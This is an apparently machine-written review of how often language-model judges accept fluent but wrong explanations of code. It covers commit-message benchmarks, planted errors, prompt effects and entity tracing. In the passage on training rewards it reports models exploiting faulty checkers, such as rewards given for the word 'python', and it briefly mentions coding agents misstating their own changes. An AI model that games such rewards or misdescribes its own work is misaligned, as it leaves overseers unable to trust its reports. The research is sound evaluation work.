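# How often language-model judges accept plausible but wrong explanations of code

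## What it means for a judge to accept a wrong explanation

A code explanation is natural-language text that describes what a function does, what a change to a program does, or why a program failed. Summaries, comments and commit messages (the short notes that programmers attach to each change) are all code explanations. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a good deal of this text, and other language models often grade it. A model that scores, accepts or rejects a piece of work is called a judge.

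An explanation is wrong when it contains a misdescription, a statement that the code's behaviour contradicts. Leaving something out is a different fault. *DocPrism* (2025), which presents a tool for finding errors in documentation, distinguishes misdescriptions from omissions because documentation is naturally more concise than the code it describes.

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of judges in software engineering. By its definition, a judge receives an item and a set of criteria and returns a score, a ranking or a choice, sometimes with reasons. Researchers may also show the judge a reference answer, which for code explanations means a known correct explanation or root cause. In 27 of the studies, judges graded generated code. Eight covered code summaries and one covered commit messages, so there is much less evidence on explanations than on code.

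He et al. also note that a judge can work without anyone running the code. A reading-only judge sees the code and the explanation but cannot run anything, whereas a judge with execution access can run code and see the result before it decides.

Some benchmarks use language models as judges. *SWE-QA* (2025), which tests how well models answer questions about whole code repositories, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare each answer with a reference answer and rate it on five scales, including correctness and coherence. The judge in *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) gives 0 to 5 points each for accuracy, completeness and specificity. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) used three models (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) to grade explanations of why Python programs failed. Documentation checkers similarly use a model to judge comments that people wrote. The *DocPrism* evaluation used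 functions from 20 open-source codebases in four programming languages. Developers of code assistants also turn a judge's scores into training rewards, so a judge that accepts a wrong explanation can reward a model for producing it, as well as distort a measurement.

### A five-line function and two explanations

Here is an invented Python function.

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    if n > len(items):
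        n = len(items)
    recent = items[-n:]
    return recent
```

A correct explanation is that, for n of 1 or more, the code returns the last n items in their original order, or all of them if the list is shorter than n. If n is 0, the code returns the whole list.

The following explanation is fluent but misdescribes the code in one place: "Returns the last n items of the list in their original order. Requests larger than the list are handled safely by returning every item, and a request for 0 items returns an empty list."

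The expression `items[-n:]` takes everything from n places before the end of the list onward. When n is 0, `-n` is also 0, which is the start of the list, so Python returns the whole list. A reader can easily miss this because the function's name implies that it returns no items when n is 0. The wrong explanation matches that expectation and is right for every positive n. To find the error by reading, someone has to put 0 into the fourth line and remember how Python handles it.

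Running the function is much easier. `last_items([7, 8, 9], 0)` returns `[7, 8, 9]`, which shows that the explanation is wrong. The input has to be well chosen, because n = 1, 2 or 50 would not expose the error, and neither would n = 0 with an empty list. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case from a widely used Java library, where a comment describes a text comparison as case-insensitive but the code is case-sensitive.

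### Two errors and their rates

A judge that gives a yes or no can go wrong in two ways.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation is right** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **Explanation is wrong** | false acceptance | correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong explanations that the judge accepts as right. It equals 1 minus recall, the share of wrong explanations that the judge catches. The false rejection rate is the share of right explanations that the judge marks as wrong. Researchers need both rates because a judge that accepts every explanation has a false rejection rate of zero and is 95% accurate on a set where 95% of explanations are right.

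Each rate describes one row of the table. Someone who relies on the judge cares about a column, because they want to know how many of the explanations it accepted are wrong. That number depends on how many were wrong to begin with. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. Suppose this judge grades 1,000 explanations.

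| Wrong at the start | Wrong and accepted | Right and accepted | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 15 | 855 | 87% | 1.7% |
| 250 (25%) | 75 | 675 | 75% | 10% |
| 500 (50%) | 150 | 450 | 60% | 25% |
| 800 (80%) | 240 | 180 | 42% | 57% |

The judge is the same in every row, but under 2% of the explanations it accepts are wrong when the writer is careful, and more than half are wrong when the writer is poor. The share it accepts is also a bad estimate of the share that is right. It is too high for the poor writer (42% accepted, 20% right) and too low for the careful one (87% accepted, 95% right). In the row where 25% of explanations are wrong, the two shares match only because 75 false acceptances cancel 75 false rejections.

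Lee and colleagues recommend a standard correction, which subtracts the false acceptance rate from the share accepted and divides the result by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. For the 50% row, that gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50, the true share. The correction needs a sample of explanations already known to be right or wrong. It corrects only the overall share, so the 150 wrong explanations remain among the accepted ones, unidentified. It can also mislead when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a biology case in which the judge could barely tell correct from incorrect outputs for one of two models, and several correction methods ranked the models in the wrong order with confidence.

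### How researchers know which explanations are wrong

Nobody can compute these rates without a source of truth other than the judge. The studies draw on four, and each has blind spots.

In deliberate alteration, researchers change a correct explanation to make it false, for example by replacing "returns the whole list" with "returns an empty list". They then know which statement is wrong and have a correct version to compare it with. But planted errors may not resemble the ones that occur in practice, an objection that Kiecker and colleagues raise against earlier datasets. Some alterations also leave the explanation true. To plant a boundary error in an explanation of `last_items`, someone might change "all of them if the list is shorter than n" to "all of them if the list is no longer than n", but the new sentence would still be correct.

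Human labels come from people who read the code and rate the explanation. Researchers measure how much the raters agree with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found an alpha of only about 0.2 in an older collection of ratings of how adequately summaries cover the code. Their own raters, who had clear guidelines, reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, since three raters who all overlook how the code handles zero would still agree perfectly.

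In *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*, Panthaplackel and colleagues (2020) built a dataset from the histories of software projects, using developers' edits to label comments as right or wrong. If a developer changed a method and its comment together, the researchers treated the old comment as wrong for the new code. If only the method changed, they treated the comment as right. They acknowledged noise in both directions, since some developers merely reword a comment and others forget to fix one that has become false.

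In *CCISolver*, Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) later checked 600 comments labelled "inconsistent" in this dataset and found no contradiction with the code in 274 of them (45.67%). Of the edits to those 274 comments, 219 had only added or removed information, and the rest fixed typos, changed capital letters or swapped words. A perfect judge would accept all 274, but anyone who trusted the labels would report a false acceptance rate of 46%. Checking by hand reduces the problem but yields small datasets. Kiecker and colleagues ended up with 71 inconsistent pairs of code and documentation and 814 consistent ones. In a dataset built from developers' edits, a mistake that no developer noticed also cannot be labelled as a mistake.

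Execution, or an exact oracle, can settle whether an explanation is correct. A documentation-derived test is one that a person or model writes from the explanation alone and then runs on the real code. For example, the wrong explanation of `last_items` implies that a request for 0 items returns an empty list, and a test of that would fail. A failure is strong evidence that the explanation is wrong, provided that the test reflects it correctly. A pass is weaker evidence, because the tests may omit the input that would expose the error. Test suites can miss even obvious failures. Crupi and colleagues found that for 9 of 230 Java problems in a published benchmark, a function with an empty body passed every test. For another 17, a function that only returned a default value passed every test.

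An exact oracle, a procedure that computes the right answer for every possible case, closes that gap where one exists. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of why a rule system refused a request, such as an application for food assistance. The seven rule systems were small enough for a computer to check every combination of facts, 5,376 in the largest. A person or a model still has to read the prose, and Arunkumar used a language model to extract the facts that each explanation cited. On 200 explanations that a person also labelled, the model's reading and the person's led to the same verdict 95% of the time. An oracle of this kind also checks only the property it was built to check, here whether changing the cited facts could reverse the refusal.

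### Why a score from 1 to 5 is not a verdict on truth

Many judges return a score, and the scoring criteria may have little to do with whether the explanation is correct. In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate code explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, depth, relevance and accessibility, but not correctness. A judge could follow that rubric exactly and still give the wrong account of `last_items` a 5.

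Adding a scale for correctness helps, as long as its score isn't hidden in a total. In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored answers about code repositories from 1 to 10 on five scales. GPT-4.1 averaged 3.42 for correctness and 9.23 for clarity when it answered without access to the repository. When it could search the files, correctness doubled to 6.86 but clarity hardly moved (9.13), so the clarity score gave almost no indication of whether the model had looked at the code.

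Someone has to pick a cut-off to turn scores into verdicts, and the error rates depend on that choice. Suppose a judge gives three right explanations 5, 4 and 4, and two wrong ones 4 and 3. Accepting scores of 4 and above gives a false acceptance rate of 50% and no false rejections. Accepting only 5s eliminates false acceptances, but the judge then rejects two of the three right explanations. AUROC avoids the choice by measuring the chance that a judge scores a random right explanation above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example it is 5 out of 6, or 0.83. A judge that gave every explanation a 4 would have a respectable average score but an AUROC of 0.5.

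A judge's score may also depend on who wrote the text. A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than equally good output from others.

### When the judge supplies the reward

Weyssow and colleagues used their GPT-3.5-Turbo scores to train a smaller model to favour the kind of response that had scored high. Lyu and colleagues used a judge to reward a model's answers during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). To guard against fluent but incorrect answers, they gave correctness a weight of 0.3, clarity 0.1 and each of the other three scales 0.2. These weights limit the problem but don't remove it. An answer with 1 for correctness and 10 on everything else would score 0.73 out of 1, slightly more than an answer with 10 for correctness and 6 on everything else (0.72). This example is extreme because a judge that notices an error will probably mark down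 the reasoning too, but a judge that misses the error won't lower any score because of it.

In their training method, GRPO, the model produces several answers to one question, the judge scores each, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. If a judge gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it passes the correct explanation of `last_items` and a fluent wrong one but fails two others, the average score is 0.5. Both passed explanations beat the average by the same margin, so training reinforces them equally, even though one is wrong about the zero case. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

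The harm depends on the kind of error. If a judge errs at random, the useful part of the reward is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates (0.6 for the judge in the worked example), and the model mostly learns more slowly. In one mathematics experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. When a checker wrongly rewarded arithmetic answers for containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. None of these experiments involved code explanations, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject. If a judge tends to accept confident statements about boundary cases without checking them, a model in training can learn to produce more such statements.

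A final evaluation by a similar judge might miss the damage, because that judge could accept the same errors and count them as progress. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work. They used different judge models for training and evaluation, and they found no significant gaming in a preliminary look at individual cases.

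## Commit messages altered to misdescribe the change

Every commit message comes with a diff, which lists the lines the change removed and added. Researchers can take a message that fits its diff, alter one claim in it, and ask a judge whether the two still agree. CodeFuse-CommitEval, a benchmark from November 2025, contains almost 20,000 messages altered this way. It tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as judges that only read the code.

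The developers report that the judges caught 85.95% of the altered messages on average, but their detailed results suggest 63.8%. If the lower figure is right, the judges accepted about 36% of the altered messages rather than 14%.

### How the developers built the dataset

The researchers drew 50,000 commits at random from a collection of open-source Apache projects. In the final dataset, the messages average 85 characters and the diffs average 36 lines. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the messages, choosing a suitable rule for each from a set of seven. For example, it could change a file path only in a message that mentioned a file.

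| Alteration | What the new message does | Written | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | names the wrong function | 1,103 | 381 |
| File path | names the wrong file | 668 | 189 |
| Component | names the wrong part of the program | 11,717 | 5,242 |
| Operation | swaps the action, such as "remove" for "add" | 12,560 | 6,856 |
| Purpose | gives a wrong reason for the change | 8,061 | 2,983 |
| Missing feature | leaves out significant changes | 461 | 176 |
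| Added feature | claims an extra change that never happened | 15,379 | 4,140 |
| Total | | 49,949 | 19,967 |

Messages with a missing feature are incomplete but may not misdescribe the change. They make up under 1% of the altered messages and hardly affect the totals.

The last column shows the messages left after verification. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own message from each diff and compared it with the original and altered messages. It kept an original only if it meant the same as its own message. It kept an altered message only if its own message agreed with the original and disagreed with the altered one. This left 32,160 original and 19,967 altered messages, so 38% of the messages in the final set are wrong.

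The developers then checked 100 altered messages of each of the seven types by hand and found that 694 of the 700 were wrong as intended. Most of the failures involved operations, where an alteration could turn "update some code" into "add some code" and leave the message true. After weighting by the size of each type, an estimated 98.33% of all altered messages are wrong, so bad labels cannot explain false acceptance rates of 20% or more. The developers report no such check of the originals, so the false rejection rates depend on Claude Sonnet 4's classification of which originals were accurate.

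Each judge read each message and diff five times, and the majority verdict counted.

### Two columns that appear to be swapped

The developers define recall as the share of altered messages that a judge catches, and specificity as the share of originals that it accepts. They report averages of 85.95% and 63.8%, and conclude that judges are good at spotting wrong messages and weaker at recognising right ones. But the rates they list for how often each judge caught each type of alteration support the opposite conclusion. Here is the arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3.1, recomputed from the paper's tables.

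| Alteration | Messages | Detection rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function name | 381 | 65.88% | 251 |
| File path | 189 | 78.84% | 149 |
| Component | 5,242 | 76.84% | 4,028 |
| Operation | 6,856 | 73.63% | 5,048 |
| Purpose | 2,983 | 49.98% | 1,491 |
| Missing feature | 176 | 73.30% | 129 |
| Added feature | 4,140 | 84.30% | 3,490 |
| Total | 19,967 | 73.05% | 14,586 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore caught 73.05% of the altered messages. The paper lists this same figure as the model's specificity and gives its recall as 89.46%. The same calculation matches the paper's specificity figures to two decimal places for all six judges.

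The accuracy figures support the same reading. If DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 73.05% of the altered messages and accepted 89.46% of the originals, its accuracy on the whole set is about 83.2%, which matches the paper. With the columns as labelled, its accuracy would be 79.3%. Also, of the 1,507 commits that all six judges got wrong, 1,272 had altered messages, which would be odd if judges were better at judging altered messages than originals.

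The developers' software probably counted "consistent" as the positive answer, while their text treats "inconsistent" as positive. The precision column also fits this explanation, since it gives the share of accepted messages that are right. The results below use the corrected labels.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 14.9% | 17.3% | 10.1% |
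| gpt-oss-20B | 20.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.1% | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 40.2% | 15.4% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 11.9% | 35.4% |
| Average | 36.2% | 14.0% | 19.7% |

Only Kimi-K2 rejected correct messages more often than it accepted wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest judge, was almost useless as a screen: 38% of all the messages it judged were wrong, as were 35% of those it accepted. It also raises the average, which is 28% for the other five. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones exist now.

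### Wrong names and wrong reasons

The false acceptance rate depends heavily on what the message gets wrong. These rates are 100% minus the corresponding figures in the same detection table.

| Alteration | Kimi-K2 | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-30B | Mistral-Small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 9% | 10% | 21% | 35% | 20% | 68% |
| Component | 8% | 12% | 23% | 40% | 26% | 77% |
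| Added feature | 6% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 55% | 83% |
| Operation | 18% | 25% | 26% | 28% | 35% | 74% |
| Missing feature | 15% | 19% | 27% | 45% | 36% | 74% |
| Function name | 18% | 17% | 34% | 48% | 33% | 82% |
| Purpose | 33% | 48% | 50% | 46% | 59% | 84% |

Wrong file paths are the easiest alterations to catch, on average. The diff lists the path of every file it touches, so a judge only has to compare two strings. Judges differ most on messages that claim a feature the diff doesn't contain. To reject one, a judge has to check the whole diff and find nothing that matches the claim. gpt-oss-20B accepted 4% of these messages, while Mistral-Small accepted more than half.

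The judges accepted messages with a wrong purpose most often. Four judges accepted between 46% and 59% of them, and even Kimi-K2 accepted a third. One example is from the database Apache Doris. In the altered message, the purpose of removing a debugging hook is to make a count of written bytes more accurate "for improved monitoring". The diff deletes one line that could make the function return zero during debugging. According to the original commit, the programmer deleted the line to fix a bug it could cause. gpt-oss-20B accepted the altered message under every prompt tested. Its step-by-step answer was that the line could distort the count, so deleting it improved accuracy.

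That reasoning is hard to fault from the diff alone. The line could produce a false zero, although the developers count the message as wrong because removing a debugging line doesn't improve monitoring. Running a test, as Kiecker and colleagues do to check documentation, wouldn't settle the matter either, because why someone made a change can't be determined from the output. A false purpose often misdescribes the programmer's intent in a way that the code's behaviour doesn't contradict. The developers acknowledge that many purposes are difficult or impossible to infer from a diff.

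Some of the purpose alterations may be impossible to detect from the diff alone. Leaving them all out lowers the average false acceptance rate only from 36% to 33%, and gpt-oss-20B's rate from 20% to 15%.

The judges also tended to miss the same messages. All six accepted 1,272 of the altered messages, or 6.4%. If their errors were independent, the chance of all six accepting a given wrong message would be the product of their false acceptance rates, about 0.09%, and all six would accept only about 19 messages. Mislabelled items explain part of the gap, since about 330 of the altered messages may be true. Purposes that can't be determined and blind spots the judges share presumably explain much of the rest. Whatever the cause, adding judges to a panel gives much less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

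### Prompts that trade one error for another

The developers tried three changes to the basic prompt. The first added two worked examples, one of a message that fits its diff and one of a message that doesn't. The second added an instruction to work through five steps before giving a verdict. The third added 20 lines of code on either side of each change. Each cell below gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate.

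| Judge | Basic prompt | Worked examples | Step by step | 20 lines of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 15% / 17% | 22% / 9% | 8% / 22% | 17% / 15% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20% / 11% | 25% / 6% | 22% / 9% | 22% / 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27% / 11% | 33% / 7% | 26% / 11% | 30% / 9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 37% / 18% | 42% / 14% | 43% / 16% | 41% / 16% |
| Mistral-Small | 40% / 15% | 47% / 10% | 49% / 9% | 55% / 10% |
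| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% / 12% | 64% / 19% | 30% / 46% | 72% / 19% |

The developers call worked examples the most reliable improvement, and accuracy did rise for all six judges. With the labels corrected, however, five of the six accepted more wrong messages with the examples than without them. Accuracy still rose because most of the messages in the set are right. With worked examples, Kimi-K2 caught about 1,470 fewer altered messages but accepted about 2,810 more originals, for a net gain of about 1,340 correct verdicts. If half the messages had been wrong, four of the six judges would have been less accurate with the examples, assuming the same error rates. Someone who wants to stop wrong messages would probably be better off without these two examples.

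The choice of examples may be to blame. The mismatched example pairs a message about a new sorting algorithm with a diff that only makes a text comparison ignore case. A judge that expects wrong messages to be this far off could accept subtler errors. In one case that fits this explanation, a message from the Apache Weex project describes adding a parent to `renderObject`, but the diff adds it to `domObject`, a different kind of object. Kimi-K2 rejected the message under the basic prompt. After seeing the examples, it attributed the difference to loose terminology and accepted the message, and so did every other judge. Kimi-K2's original rejection wasn't entirely sound, though. It also objected to the words "when it is created" because it couldn't see the nearby line that creates the object.

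Step-by-step prompts had no consistent effect across judges. They halved Kimi-K2's false acceptance rate and cut Llama-3.1-8B's from 78% to 30%, but both judges also rejected more correct messages. Llama-3.1-8B rejected nearly half of the correct messages. The same prompts increased false acceptance for Qwen3-30B, Mistral-Small and gpt-oss-20B. The number of altered messages that all six judges accepted fell from 1,272 to 518 with step-by-step prompts, but rose to 1,737 with worked examples.

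With extra context, every judge except Llama-3.1-8B accepted altered messages more often. The developers describe the context as helpful to larger models because the accuracy of gpt-oss-20B and Kimi-K2 improved slightly, but both models caught fewer altered messages. However, four judges, including those two, caught more wrong function names with context, perhaps because the extra lines sometimes showed the real name.

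The kind of context a judge gets seems to matter more than the amount. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) gave judges of code summaries the definitions of functions and classes that the code refers to but does not contain. Adding these definitions to G-Eval, an existing scoring prompt, moved GPT-4.1-mini's scores closer to human ratings, and did the same for most of the other five models tested. A definition from another file can show directly whether a claim is true, whereas twenty neighbouring lines may contain nothing relevant.

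Other studies also found that asking for more analysis can make judges too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models can tell if code meets a written requirement. Models often called correct code defective, and did so more when the prompt also required an explanation and a correction. *DocPrism* found that standard prompts led models to flag far too many functions, often because some detail of the code was undocumented. The basic CommitEval prompt can lead to the same mistake because the judge must say whether the message leaves out any important changes, and it can answer yes for a short message that is entirely true.

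Elaborate prompts can still be worthwhile. *HalluJudge* (2026) compared four prompts for spotting code-review comments that the code does not support. The best, a tree-of-thought prompt that has the model explore several lines of reasoning, reached a recall of 0.85, or a false acceptance rate of about 15%. It also cost the most to run.

### Whether the filter removed the hardest messages

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered messages and then filtered out 60% of them. The filter was meant to remove messages that were still true, and some of the discarded messages were true. But it also removed any wrong message that the model couldn't distinguish from its own reading of the diff, and these convincing errors matter most in a test of false acceptance. The manual check can't show how many were removed, because the developers checked only messages that passed the filter.

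If only a tenth of the 29,982 discarded messages were wrong in ways that gpt-oss-20B would also have missed, adding them back would raise its false acceptance rate from 20% to 31%. The filter probably lowered the false rejection rate too, because it removed original messages whose meaning Claude Sonnet 4 failed to reproduce from the diff. These would include accurate messages that gave a reason the diff doesn't show.

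A later benchmark offers some evidence that models dispute genuine errors. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, planted small errors in answers about code and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to flag doubtful items in the test set. After a further blind review, they settled the disputed items themselves by checking the original code. Of the 44 disputed errors, 41 were genuine. Deleting every disputed item would have removed mostly valid and possibly difficult test items. Their benchmark differs from CommitEval in many ways, so this proportion does not carry over to the 29,982 discarded messages.

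The same uncertainty affects datasets of outdated comments. Zhong and colleagues found that nearly half of the "inconsistent" labels they sampled were false. They built a cleaner dataset, CCIBench, by having GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B vote on which comments were wrong. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, trained a detector on each version. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.89% on the old dataset and 93.38% on CCIBench. Earlier detectors also improved, one from 81.96% to 87.15%. Better labels would raise scores, but so would removing comments that the three models found hard, and these results can't separate the two effects.

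*Delulu* (2026), which covers errors in code completions rather than explanations, searched for items that fool judges, then checked them by running the code and having experts review it. Before that search, four frontier models judged about 40,000 pairs of completions. A judge got credit for a pair only if it accepted the correct completion and rejected the wrong one, so guessing would earn 25%. On invented imports (references to packages or modules that do not exist), every judge scored below 56%. Some labels at that stage were wrong, so the judges may have been better than these scores suggest. Selecting hard items produces higher error rates than a judge would have on ordinary work, while CommitEval's filter probably produces lower ones.

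*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies the errors that coding agents make in their own pull-request descriptions. No filter can make planted errors resemble these.

### Errors planted in summaries and answers

Judges did better in two studies of commit messages, but these studies measured agreement with people. In *CommitSuite* (2026), three developers marked messages on five yes-or-no criteria and settled disagreements by discussion. A model's marks were about as reliable as those of the individual developers, or slightly more reliable. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on 800 messages almost as well as the raters agreed with each other, when it was given worked examples and told to reason step by step.

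When few messages are wrong, a judge can miss many of the errors and still score high on both agreement and accuracy. Deliberately altering messages avoids this problem by supplying plenty of wrong ones.

Bae and colleagues tested language-model judges on code summaries. ChatGPT wrote long summaries of 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions, and each summary contained at least one false sentence. Three people, starting from labels proposed by models, rated each summary's factual consistency from 1 to 5. When GPT-4.1-mini gave each summary a single score, its correlation with the human ratings was about 0.40 for Python and 0.36 for Java, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had correlations of only 0.15 to 0.25 with the G-Eval prompt.

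Bae and colleagues got somewhat better results by asking the judge narrower questions. Their method has it check one sentence at a time for wrong names, wrong types, wrong functionality and irrelevant or unsupported content. This raised the correlations to 0.46 and 0.48 when the judge also saw the relevant outside definitions. Without them, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.44. The method's scores also depended less on how the prompt was worded. Across three versions of the prompt, agreement between its scores on Java summaries was 0.73, compared with 0.40 for G-Eval.

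The judge's verdicts on single sentences were about 93% accurate, but the false acceptance rate can't be calculated from that figure, because many of the sentences it checked may have contained no error.

Kovács and colleagues set the judge a harder task, quoting the exact words that are wrong. They start from a correct answer, have a model make one or two small edits, and record which characters changed. Most of their answers about code are proposed fixes, but some are written instructions for an edit. Another part of the benchmark has answers that report what a test run or a search printed, which are closer to explanations.

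On the code answers, Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, marked 59% of the wrong text, but only 13% of the text it marked was wrong. gpt-oss-120b marked 50% of the wrong text, with about the same precision. On whole answers, Nemotron's F1 was 0.70, barely better than the 0.67 a judge would get by flagging every answer. Four models built to check answers against sources did no better. They flagged between 73% and 100% of the altered answers, but also most of the correct ones.

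These judges were far too strict, whereas most of the CommitEval judges were too lenient. The difference probably comes from the evidence. A diff contains the change that a commit message describes, so a judge can check each claim against it. Kovács and colleagues found that judges often treated correct new lines in a proposed fix as fabricated because they weren't in the repository yet. In the same study, gpt-oss-120b did better when the evidence was a document. With a general prompt, its F1 for locating wrong text was 0.18 on code answers, 0.33 on reports of tool output and 0.67 on answers about README files, which introduce software projects.

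Training on labelled errors helped much more than size. A model with 2 billion parameters trained by Kovács and colleagues reached 0.60 on code answers, 0.72 on tool output and 0.87 on README files. Nguyen and colleagues' small detector of outdated comments beat three fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters each. On CCIBench it missed 7% of the outdated comments, while the best of the larger models missed 14%. In each study, the training and test errors came from the same process, so the detector may partly have learned how that process makes or labels errors. Kovács and colleagues guarded against this by discarding edits that contained giveaway words such as "incorrect" and by testing on repositories that were not in the training data.

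## Errors that models make on their own when they describe code

Mistakes that models make on their own may be harder to catch than planted ones, because whatever in the code misled the model that explained it can also mislead the judge.

*ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) collects such mistakes in the CodeSumEval dataset. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters summarised Java methods from open-source projects, and eight Java experts checked the results. Checking one summary often took half an hour or more, so the dataset has only 411 summaries. Of these, 130 (32%) misdescribe at least one entity, meaning a class, method, variable or other named item.

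Single statements are wrong much less often than whole summaries. The experts labelled 9,933 pairs of an entity and the sentences that mention it. They marked 303 pairs (3%) as incorrect and 606 (6%) as irrelevant because the sentences didn't describe the entity. With about 24 entities per summary, even a model that is nearly always right about each entity will often produce a summary with an error.

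### Why models misdescribe code

Maharaj and colleagues sort the causes into four groups. The most common is complex code, such as long conditions or recursive functions. The next is the model's lack of knowledge, for example of a library that the code uses. The third is misleading names. A method called `getJobID` only returns −1, but Granite-20B said that it connects to a database and looks up the job. The fourth is other text in the code, such as comments. Llama3-70B described an input as a list of name-value pairs because an old commented-out line used that format.

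*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models rely on names and familiar patterns. The researchers made a small change to a program's behaviour, asked a model to explain both versions, and had a person compare the explanations. The model passed if the person could identify the change from the explanations alone. Any errors in the explanations were the model's own, even though the researchers had introduced the bug in the code.

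They made three changes to each of 50 short Python programs written by people. These are the shares of changes that showed up in the explanations:

| Type of change | What changes | GPT-4 (2023 version) | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | a line disappears, repeats or moves | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | an arithmetic or logical operator | 44% | 88% |
| Value | a constant or parameter | 58% | 92% |
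| All 150 changes | | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 also explained 12 programs that the researchers had created with its help, with 324 changes in total. It passed in 76.5% of cases for single functions, 33.3% for programs with one class, 28.4% for programs with several classes and 17.3% for programs that run several threads at once. The type of change and its position in the file made no significant difference. GPT-5.2 explained only the 50 short programs, so its score of 85.3% is probably a best case.

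In some of its failures, GPT-4 misdescribed the code. After the researchers deleted the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, its explanation still included the increment. In another program, they made a function print the contents of customers' shopping carts but left the label "Wallet: " in place, and GPT-4 wrote that the function printed wallet balances. A judge could accept these explanations if, like GPT-4, it relied on the usual form of merge sort or on the label.

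Other explanations were too general to mention the altered line, so they were true of both versions. Khatib and colleagues also count these as failures, which means the share of explanations with a false statement is lower than the failure rate.

GPT-5.2 described the code as wrong in more than 48% of the cases it passed, using phrases such as "will crash". Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may be detecting departures from standard algorithms rather than determining what the code does. If so, it would do worse on code that follows no well-known pattern.

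### Tracing each name back to the code

The Entity Tracing Framework, Maharaj and colleagues' method for checking code summaries, starts with a parser that lists every entity in the code. GPT-4o lists the entities in the summary, and string matching pairs them with those in the code. If an entity in the summary has no match, the sentences that mention it count as unsupported. For each matched entity, the framework collects every sentence that mentions it and uses a model to check whether they describe it correctly. The framework rejects the summary if any description is wrong.

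With GPT-4o as the judge, this method reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.28 when GPT-4o judged the whole summary at once. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 0.42 to 0.64 and Mixtral-8x22B from 0.45 to 0.61. These scores average the F1 for wrong summaries and the F1 for right ones. On this dataset, rejecting every summary would score 0.24 and accepting every summary would score 0.41.

GPT-4o's 0.28 is therefore close to the score for rejecting everything. Its precision, recall and F1 imply that it rejected about 95% of both the right and the wrong summaries. With tracing, the same calculation implies that it rejected 20% to 25% of the right summaries and accepted roughly 30% of the wrong ones. Tracing made the judge far more useful, but also made it accept more wrong summaries.

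The whole-summary prompt may explain part of the gap. It required the model to list, in a strict format, the entities that the summary described incorrectly, with no way to report that there were none. A better prompt might have produced a stronger baseline.

The matching step can catch only some natural errors. Before planting the errors described in the previous section, Bae and colleagues studied 300 summaries that three models wrote without being told to make mistakes. Of the 384 errors their annotators found, 35% were wrong functionality, 33% unsupported or irrelevant context, 15% wrong types and 14% wrong names. A wrong name often has no match in the code, but a false account of what a real function does passes the matching step, so catching it depends on the judge's reading.

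Maharaj and colleagues found that judges often accepted wrong descriptions when the code called a function whose definition they could not see. The judges guessed what the function did from its name, as the writers of the descriptions had. The human experts found these cases ambiguous too. Bae and colleagues add the missing definition, which removes the need to guess.

### How often coding agents misstate their changes

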